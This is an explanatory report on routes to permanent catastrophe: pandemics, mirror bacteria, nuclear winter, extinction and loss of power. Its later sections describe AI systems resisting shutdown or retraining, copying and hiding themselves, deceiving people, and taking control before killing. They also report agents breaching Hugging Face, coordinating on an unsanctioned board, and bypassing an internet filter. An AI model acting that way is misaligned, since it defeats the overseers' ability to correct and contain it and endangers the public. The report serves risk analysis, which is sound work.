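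A global loss would be far harder to cause. A cascading failure couldn't spread between most continents' power grids, so an attacker would have to destroy equipment in dozens of separate systems and prevent repairs in all of them. The around 700 million people who have no electricity today would also lose much less than others. Many of them depend on imported grain, fertiliser or medicine, but they already know how to live without a grid. To make the harm permanent, an attacker would need something that could reach these people too and keep killing them, which destroying power stations and transformers can't do.

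## Could a biological attack do permanent harm?

A contagious disease can reach people who have never had electricity, and it can go on killing after the attacker has stopped. The pathogen multiplies in each patient and can spread to others, so the damage can grow without further attacks. Even so, most epidemics in history have ended or declined to low levels.

### Why most epidemics end

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If R is 2, ten cases lead to 20 new ones in the next round of infection, then 40, and 10,240 in the tenth round. If R is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and the same ten cases lead to a total of only

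10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 cases,

counting the first ten. An epidemic dies out if R stays below 1, even though some patients are still infecting others.

Call the value at the very start R₀, when nobody is immune and everyone behaves normally. Later on,

R = R₀ × s × c,

where s is the share of people who can still catch the disease and c is the number of contacts people have, as a share of the normal number. If R₀ is 3, half the population is immune and people have 60% of their usual contacts, R is 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. Vaccines lower s without anyone having to fall ill. Fear lowers c, and people usually take more care when a disease is deadlier. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people and ended mostly because health workers isolated patients and families changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

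If people did nothing at all, an epidemic with an R₀ of 3 would start to shrink once two-thirds of them had caught it. It would still infect many more on the way down. In the simplest model, the share A that it eventually infects satisfies

A = 1 − e^(−R₀A),

which gives about 94%. The other 6% escape because the virus runs out of new people to infect before it reaches them. Real populations don't mix evenly, so the true share is usually lower.

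Immunity can fade and viruses can change, so a disease may keep circulating after an epidemic ends. COVID-19 has done this, as did the 1918 influenza virus. A disease can therefore persist without causing permanent harm if the damage it does each year becomes small enough for a society to live with.

### Recovery after 1918 and COVID-19

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3% of the world's population (estimates range from 17 million to 100 million). Life expectancy in the United States fell from about 51 years in 1917 to 39 in 1918, then rose to about 55 in 1919. Life expectancy is calculated from a single year's death rates, so the rebound shows that death rates were no longer abnormally high, not that survivors had recovered from their losses. But schools, factories and governments were working again.

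The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* puts the total at around 30 million. World economic output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, then recovered to 78.4 by 2023. Some effects have lasted longer, including lower test scores among children who missed school.

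By most measures, the world recovered from both pandemics despite their enormous death tolls, but neither killed more than a few per cent of its people. The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europeans, and Europe's institutions also survived.

After 1492, diseases from Europe, together with war and forced labour, may have killed around nine in ten of the inhabitants of the Americas within about a century and a half. Many languages and states disappeared for good. The effect of the diseases is hard to separate from that of the conquest, because the colonists took the land and kept the survivors from rebuilding. But the case shows that an epidemic can contribute to permanent harm when something else blocks recovery.

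### What an engineered pandemic would have to do

A pandemic leaves machines intact, so it could cause a collapse only by removing the people who run them. Suppose a power plant has 100 trained workers and needs 40 to keep running. The plant would stay open if a disease killed ten of them, but it would close if 70 stayed home out of fear. Fear could therefore do more damage to essential services than the deaths. Operators can prepare by providing good protective equipment and letting key staff live on site, as some New York grid operators did in spring 2020. A pandemic could also hit every country at about the same time, leaving no healthy region to send help.

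Extinction would require far more. A disease that infected 94% of people and killed 90% of those infected would leave about 15% of the population, or some 1.3 billion people, alive. Rodriguez estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. To reach that range, a pandemic would have to leave fewer than one person in 100,000 alive. It would have to reach islands, ships and remote villages, kill almost everyone it infected, and do so before people could protect themselves.

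Isolation has worked against very contagious diseases. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbours to infected ships, and nobody there died of influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship in and lost about a fifth of its people. Evolution may also make a very lethal disease less deadly. In 1950 Australia released a virus to control its rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had taken over because their hosts lived longer and infected more rabbits. The rabbits also became more resistant, and they are still abundant in Australia.

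There are reasons to think an engineered disease could be worse than any natural one. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host gives them no advantage, whereas a designer might want a pathogen to kill. An attacker could also strike again after the first outbreak. Immunity gives less protection against a very deadly disease, because fewer people survive to become immune and slow its spread. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. These are his personal judgements, which no data set could confirm.

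Disease has driven some animal species to extinction. Scientists attribute the probable loss of about 90 amphibian species to a fungus that people have carried around the world. The fungus can wipe out a rare frog because it also lives in hundreds of other species, so it persists as that frog becomes scarce. But a disease that infects only humans becomes less likely to spread as people become fewer and more scattered. Such a disease could kill billions, and recovery might take generations, but permanent harm seems unlikely unless the organism can thrive without human hosts.

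### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, if anyone made them, might do permanent harm. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms of all these molecules. None exists, and none could evolve from today's life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

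In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of the scientists had hoped to build a mirror cell themselves, and most had at first doubted that one could pose a major risk.

The main concern is that immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Immune systems detect bacteria with molecules that fit parts of the invader, as a glove fits a hand, and a reversed molecule usually doesn't fit. Ordinary bacteria often slip through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until their numbers alone could kill the host. They wouldn't need the specialised tools that ordinary germs use to invade a particular species,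 so they might infect people, animals and plants.

Mirror bacteria might also do well in soil and water. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't reproduce in a mirror cell, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria probably couldn't digest one. In an experiment described by Cooper and Sweere (2026) in *Microbial Primer*, researchers could still detect a piece of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while the ordinary version lasted only a day. This suggests that few natural processes break down mirror molecules, though a living cell would also have to survive cold and drought.

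On the other hand, mirror bacteria would have less to eat, because many nutrients have a handedness too. They could spread only if they divided faster than they died. Suppose an ordinary population grows by 100% a day through division but loses as much to predators, viruses and other causes, so its size stays constant. A mirror population that grew by only 30% a day but lost just 10% would increase by 20% a day, or about 237-fold in a month. If scarce food held its growth to 8% a day, the same losses would wipe it out. Cooper and Sweere think that many places have enough nutrients without handedness to support growth, and that the bacteria would evolve to use more.

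Once established, mirror bacteria would be almost impossible to remove. Medicines could protect some patients, and two existing families of antibiotics should still work, but nobody could treat all the world's soil and oceans. Scientists might release an engineered predator, but in a well-mixed population, a predator that eats only one kind of prey can't eliminate it. The predators starve as the prey becomes rare, and the surviving prey then recovers. Adamala and colleagues conclude that countermeasures could prevent only a fraction of the damage.

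The spread of mirror bacteria would fit the definition of permanent harm better than any attack on infrastructure does. The bacteria would persist indefinitely, and nobody could restore the ecosystems they changed or the species they wiped out. Adamala and colleagues can't rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", and they add that even a mirror bacterium with a narrower range could do irreversible harm. Such a loss would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. People might survive in protected buildings on protected crops, although nobody knows how many or for how long.

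Permanence also changes how safe a laboratory has to be. Suppose each laboratory that kept mirror bacteria had a 0.1% chance per year of an escape that took hold in the wild. With 50 such laboratories over 30 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Scientists could lower the risk of an accident with mirror bacteria by making them depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone who wanted to misuse the bacteria could undo the change. With an ordinary germ, removing such a safeguard might lead to one outbreak that doctors could contain.

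### Doubts about the warning

Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria would survive for long. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin says they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He also considers the alarm premature and compares it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond what science can now produce. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* quotes him calling for "rational dialogue and objective analysis", while Adamala would like a treaty banning the development of mirror cells.

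Immune evasion is also less certain than some accounts suggest. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that some natural bacteria have coats made of reversed amino acids, and that animals can produce antibodies against them. The mammalian immune system would therefore have some defence, though probably without the usual help from T cells.

Much depends on whether each of the remaining defences can stop an infection alone or they all have to work together. Suppose an immune response has five parts, each with a 50% chance of working against a mirror bacterium. If any one part is enough to stop the infection, the body succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If all five have to work in sequence, it succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Cooper and Sweere don't claim to know which case is closer to the truth, but they note that two inherited disorders, each of which disables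 one part of the immune system, kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and that mirror bacteria would probably evade more than one part. Neither writer is a neutral observer, since Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the warning's signatories use to organise meetings about the risk.

Researchers could settle some of this without building anything dangerous. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says it shouldn't be hard to test whether immune systems detect mirror molecules. Other questions may stay open. In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary, scientists in Singapore accept that nobody could confirm whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones without creating them.

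The critics mostly dispute whether mirror bacteria could become established and how soon anyone could make them. They give less reason to doubt that the harm would be permanent if the bacteria spread. Someone who put the chance of establishment at only 5% could still oppose creating mirror bacteria, because the known benefits are small. Drug makers are interested in mirror molecules, which last longer in the body, but chemists can make these without a living mirror cell.

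Adamala and colleagues wrote that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. There has been progress since then. The Straits Times reports that researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living parts in 2026. It could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, but it was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive.

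### The policy response

As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. By early 2026, according to Ireland, the signatories of the warning believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders had said they wouldn't support such work. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had recommended a global moratorium. In March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

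The most concrete step came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. A footnote in the policy places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy gave agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. It doesn't ban privately funded research, and leaves that question to a working group.

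A funding rule in one country can't by itself prevent permanent harm, because a single laboratory anywhere could cause it. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, since knowledge of how to make a mirror organism could spread quickly once somebody had made one. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers want the United States to begin by cooperating with China and to work openly, because they consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising. They also warn that cooperating only with allies could provoke the competition the strategy is meant to prevent. No binding global ban existed when scientists met in Singapore at the end of September 2026.

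Scientists also disagree about where a ban should begin. Participants at a British roundtable, summarised by the Government Office for Science (2025), wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can replicate. This distinction would protect useful research, but some of the same molecules would make a mirror cell easier to build. Adamala and colleagues therefore also want to prevent the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins.

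### How much AI helps with biology

Most evidence on AI concerns more familiar threats. Language models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while performing laboratory tasks. The tasks were harmless in themselves but drew on skills relevant to misuse.

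Four of the novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%), so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole set. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about 70% of the time. It could reliably have detected only a rise to about 22% or more, over triple the rate without AI. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

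The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the far more capable models of 2026. It provides little evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from good advice.

AI developers have to make decisions without such trials. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that this threshold originally referred to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic then reworded it to require that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development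 of a novel weapon. The company called this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* places Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic is assessing its own products in these cases, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises how heavily Anthropic's assessment of a later model depends on labour-intensive tests.

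For permanent harm, CB-2 matters more than CB-1. A known agent could kill a great many people, but doctors have some experience of it and often have treatments or vaccines, and past epidemics show roughly how it spreads. With a novel agent, all of this might be missing. Mirror bacteria would be harder still to make, requiring years of laboratory work and large investments as well as knowledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that AI more capable than any then available could shorten that time considerably, according to The Straits Times. The American funding policy largely leaves this possibility open, because it allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part.

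## What would it take to kill everyone?

Most catastrophes that could kill billions of people would still leave millions alive. Extinction requires that nobody survives anywhere, or that the few survivors can't feed themselves or raise enough children to replace themselves. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain separately how a disaster could start, how it could spread, why nobody could stop it, and why no group of people could adapt.

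Public estimates of the danger from AI rarely separate human extinction from other catastrophes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds, and some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Because the question combined the two, we can't tell how many of the researchers had literal extinction in mind.

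### RAND's search for a counterexample

In May 2025, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of extinction only, not of collapses that leave survivors. They began by assuming that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

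They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that an AI would need four things whichever it used:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it were dead

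They think the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. But Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

This method can't confirm the assumption, because finding three scenarios unconvincing doesn't rule out others that nobody examined. One convincing scenario would refute it by showing that AI can cause extinction, but the word "conclusively" makes refutation hard, since a scenario that only might work isn't enough. The study is therefore more useful as an account of the obstacles than as evidence that the probability is low.

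### Nuclear war

Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could mislead the people who make them, or it could take over the systems without permission. They say they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

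The argument that nuclear weapons wouldn't kill everyone doesn't depend on keeping AI away from them. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

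Hunger would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. As *Public health and nuclear winter* explains, burning cities and industrial areas can send smoke into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds. No rain falls there to wash it out, so the smoke stays up for years, spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. In the resulting *nuclear winter*, the surface cools, rainfall declines and crops fail in countries that took no part in the war.

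Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model and fed the resulting weather into crop and fishery models. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped and half of the grain now fed to animals went to people instead. Three of their scenarios show the range of results.

| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
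|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 7% (average over five years) | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, with more and larger weapons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, its allies and Russia | About 90% (years three to four) | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The calculations use the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries covered, so even the largest war leaves roughly a billion people alive. A cruder calculation gives a similar result: people directly eat only about 55% of today's crop calories, so the remaining 10% of production could feed about 18% as many people as today (0.10 / 0.55), or 1.5 billion, if survivors shared it perfectly.

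Many survivors would be in the Southern Hemisphere, far from most of the likely targets. In the model, Australia's wheat does fairly well even after the largest war, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* works out what New Zealand's farmers might grow if all trade ended. Refugees could strain both countries. Xia and colleagues also left out radioactive contamination and the loss of fertiliser and fuel, so the death toll could be higher than they estimated.

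The cooling would eventually end, because nothing replaces the soot as it falls. If a third of the remaining soot fell each year, 150 million tonnes would shrink to about 20 million after five years and 2.6 million after ten, which is less than the smallest war in the table produces. In the simulations, the climate effects last about a decade and are worst in the first few years. If a group could feed itself through those first years, farming would then get easier.

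Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Xia's results with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. The US Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage from the explosions to the effects on society. It considered the uncertainty greatest for fires and their smoke, and for how ecosystems and people would respond. It didn't assess fallout. The committee recommended systematic comparisons between models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it also wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases.

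The National Academies committee points out that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of two, errors in the same direction would multiply to a factor of 16, while independent errors would partly cancel and typically give a factor of about four. An error of that size is easily enough to make the difference between a terrible famine and the worst one in history. The uncertainty matters less for extinction, because Reisner's position implies more survivors than Xia's, which already leaves a billion.

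RAND's result is about the weapons that exist now, and a much larger arsenal could change the answer. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's weapons but would become much more likely if an AI-driven industrial boom made arsenals many times bigger.

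### Deliberate warming

Ordinary climate change didn't meet RAND's standard for an extinction threat either, because people could move as far as the poles. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord and MacAskill also consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". One model suggests that certain clouds could break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding another 8°C of warming, though its developers stress the uncertainty.

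The RAND researchers were more worried about industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted by The Sociable. But they add that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. People could in principle do this without AI.

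These gases could cause lasting harm because almost nothing removes them. Rain doesn't wash them out, plants and oceans absorb very little of them, and the chemical reactions that destroy methane within about a decade hardly affect them. If a gas has an average lifetime of τ years, the share of a single release that remains after t years is

e^(−t/τ).

| Average lifetime | Share left after 100 years | Share left after 1,000 years |
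|---|---|---|
| 12 years (roughly methane) | 0.02% | Practically none |
| 300 years | 72% | 4% |
| 3,000 years | 97% | 72% |

The gas is what this report calls a persistent cause, because the planet would stay hot even if the attacker disappeared after releasing it. Survivors would have to endure the heat for centuries or millennia, compared with about a decade for a nuclear winter, and they might never be able to farm.

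Removing the gas would be extremely difficult because it would be so dilute. The atmosphere weighs about five million billion tonnes, so 300 million tonnes of gas would come to one kilogram in every 17,000 tonnes of air. People could try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight instead, but they would have to keep renewing the reflecting particles for as long as the gas remained. An industrial civilisation might manage that, but a few thousand survivors couldn't.

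The gas would also be very hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was making a banned ozone-destroying gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The extra emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year, although they had begun about five years before the report. A release of 300 million tonnes would be more than 20,000 times that annual amount. An attacker who stockpiled the gas first would avoid the atmospheric monitors but would have to hide factories and tanks on the scale of a major world industry.

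That need for secrecy is one reason Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Other researchers take unintended extinction more seriously. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers both intentional and unintentional ways that most or all people might be killed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI that alters the Earth's environment for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether people survive. Such an AI would lack the first item on RAND's list, the goal of causing extinction. It would still need enough power to continue once people noticed, unless the harm could spread by itself, as mirror bacteria might.

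### Reaching the last survivors

RAND's researchers couldn't determine whether pathogens present a likely extinction risk, but didn't rule it out. They thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the attacker would have to find and kill them some other way.

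Making a weapon deadlier does little to solve that problem. Suppose 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people live in well-connected places, where a catastrophe kills 99.9% of them, and the other 1% live in remote places, where it kills half. About 8 million people survive in the connected places and 41 million in the remote ones. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the connected places, the total would fall only from 49 million to 41 million. To bring the total below 80,000, the top of Rodriguez's range for likely extinction, the attacker would have to kill more than 99.9% of the people in the remote places too.

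Isolation alone doesn't guarantee survival. About a thousand people spend each winter at research stations in Antarctica, beyond the reach of most epidemics, but they depend on supplies from elsewhere. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean feed themselves and drive off visitors, which would protect them from a human disease but not from a change in the climate. An attacker would have to pursue people like them if the weapon were a disease, but not if it made the whole planet uninhabitable.

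Hunting down every surviving group could take a very long time. If there were 10,000 groups and each had a 10% chance per year of being found and killed, half would be gone in less than seven years and 99% in about 44, but the last would survive for about 93 years on average. The search would take longer if groups got better at hiding or if they split to form new ones.

An AI attacker would have to keep its own machines running throughout the attack. Today's AI needs power stations, data centres, replacement chips and people to maintain them. According to the RAND study, this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI that depended on people would therefore probably disable itself long before it had killed everyone. Robots could remove this constraint, but only if they could mine, manufacture and repair whatever they needed.

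The RAND researchers recognise that an attacker could combine methods. A pathogen wouldn't have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck where the survivors gathered. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think combined causes may be the most plausible way for disease to contribute to extinction. They point out that the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions.

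The number of people a second disaster kills depends on whether it reaches those who survived the first. Two independent disasters that each spare 1% of people would together spare 0.01%, or 820,000. But remote islands in the Southern Hemisphere are relatively good places to survive both a nuclear winter and a pandemic. If the same 1% survived both, 82 million people would be left, as many as after either disaster alone. An attacker who targeted those refuges would do much more harm than two unrelated disasters.

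### If an AI took control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that works to raise awareness of such risks, objects that RAND's researchers examined the wrong sequence of events. The researchers asked how an AI could kill everyone while people still controlled the world. The Observatory thinks an AI would more likely take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and could then kill people by any method and over any period.

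The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing had killed about one in 8,000 of its roughly nine million inhabitants. The Observatory also objects that people came up with RAND's three methods, and an AI much more intelligent than its designers might find others.

If an AI had secure control, most of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink. It would no longer have to hide chemical plants from inspectors who could close them. It could make people build the robots that would later replace them, and it could spend a century searching for isolated groups. It might not need a weapon, since preventing births everywhere would end the human species within about one lifetime. RAND's scepticism is therefore reasonable for a sudden attack on a functioning world, but it is little evidence about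 what could happen after a takeover.

Some of RAND's reasoning still holds despite this reply. To take control, an AI would already need influence over physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive people, which are two of the four capabilities on RAND's list. After taking control, it would still need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it, or a project that harmed them as a side effect.

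The Dutch case also shows the limits of control. During the occupation, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which supports the Observatory's point that control makes mass killing much easier. But thousands of people survived in hiding until Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, and it might be far better at finding people.

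The AI would have unlimited time to search for survivors only if people never regained power. If they had a 1% chance of regaining it each year, the AI would have about a 39% chance (0.99⁹³) of keeping control for the 93 years the search takes in the earlier example. If they had no chance, the loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe, whether or not the AI went on to kill anyone.

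## Can a loss of power or control be permanent?

People could lose control of their future without dying. The harm would be permanent if whoever gained power, whether a group of people or an AI system, kept preventing everyone else from taking it back. Such a ruler would be a persistent cause of harm, like a gas that keeps the planet hot for millennia, except that a ruler can respond to attempts to remove it.

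### Why tyrannies have ended

Spain became a democracy within a few years of General Franco's death in 1975. Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 when army officers turned against it. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march, and East Germany's regime collapsed within weeks. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In South Africa, the white minority government depended on black workers, whose strikes helped make apartheid unsustainable.

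None of these causes is reliable by itself. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through the deaths of two leaders and a famine. A regime usually faces several threats at once, though, and the risks add up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in any year a regime has a 2% chance of ending because its leader dies, 2% because its own forces defect, and 1% each from revolt, outside rivals and economic pressure. If these are independent, the total chance h is about 6.8% a year, and the chance of lasting t years is

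(1 − h)^t.

| Remaining threats | Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6.8% | 0.09% | Practically none |
| Outside rivals only | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| One very small threat | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime that removed four of the five threats would have a fair chance of surviving a century, but would almost certainly end within a thousand years. To last indefinitely, it would have to reduce every threat almost to zero.

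### An AI system that people can't correct

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers of advanced AI. Many people use "loss of control" for much milder events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to systems far below superhuman intelligence, and that this has long been possible.

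Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether people could regain it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear path to regaining control. They sort scenarios by severity and by *persistence*, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control can be contained, though this is difficult and perhaps very costly. "Strict" loss is permanent, and their example is extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so their classification barely covers a world in which people survive under an AI they can't remove.

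A capable AI could have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would make almost any goal it had harder to achieve. It might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, get money to buy more, and hide or defend the copies. It wouldn't grow old, and copies with the same goals would have little reason to defect, although their goals could drift apart.

People would still have some ways to regain control. They could cut power to data centres, and rival AI systems could help find copies of the AI. The machines would also need human maintenance until robots could do it. An AI might avoid a shutdown by making itself useful instead of fighting. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. They recommend independent fallback systems, staff who retain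 the old skills, and tested procedures for switching over.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems ever wider access. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have enough capability and access that a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. They think this danger would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, because a well-aligned system could still malfunction. They therefore advise developers to give each system only the permissions its task requires.

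Agents have already reached real systems without authorisation, breaking into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test between 11 and 13 July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and moved to contain them.

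That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

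The developers contained these incidents, and the agents in the Hugging Face case seem to have been seeking information about a test rather than lasting power. The incidents are good evidence that agents can cross boundaries and coordinate in ways nobody intended, but weak evidence that an agent could survive a determined effort to stop it. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, which is less reassuring because a more capable system could use a week to spread.

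Misuse of an open-weight model could plausibly start a loss of control. Someone could download the model, remove its safeguards and tell it to acquire money and copy itself, with no developer monitoring it. The copies might be a nuisance for years, but to take lasting control they would have to defeat companies and governments that would probably have stronger models and far more computing power. A developer's own most advanced system would face less opposition at first, so it seems more likely to cause a permanent loss of control. That would change if released models caught up with the best private ones, or if the defenders' models were also misaligned.

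### A small group that seizes a state

Even the most powerful rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

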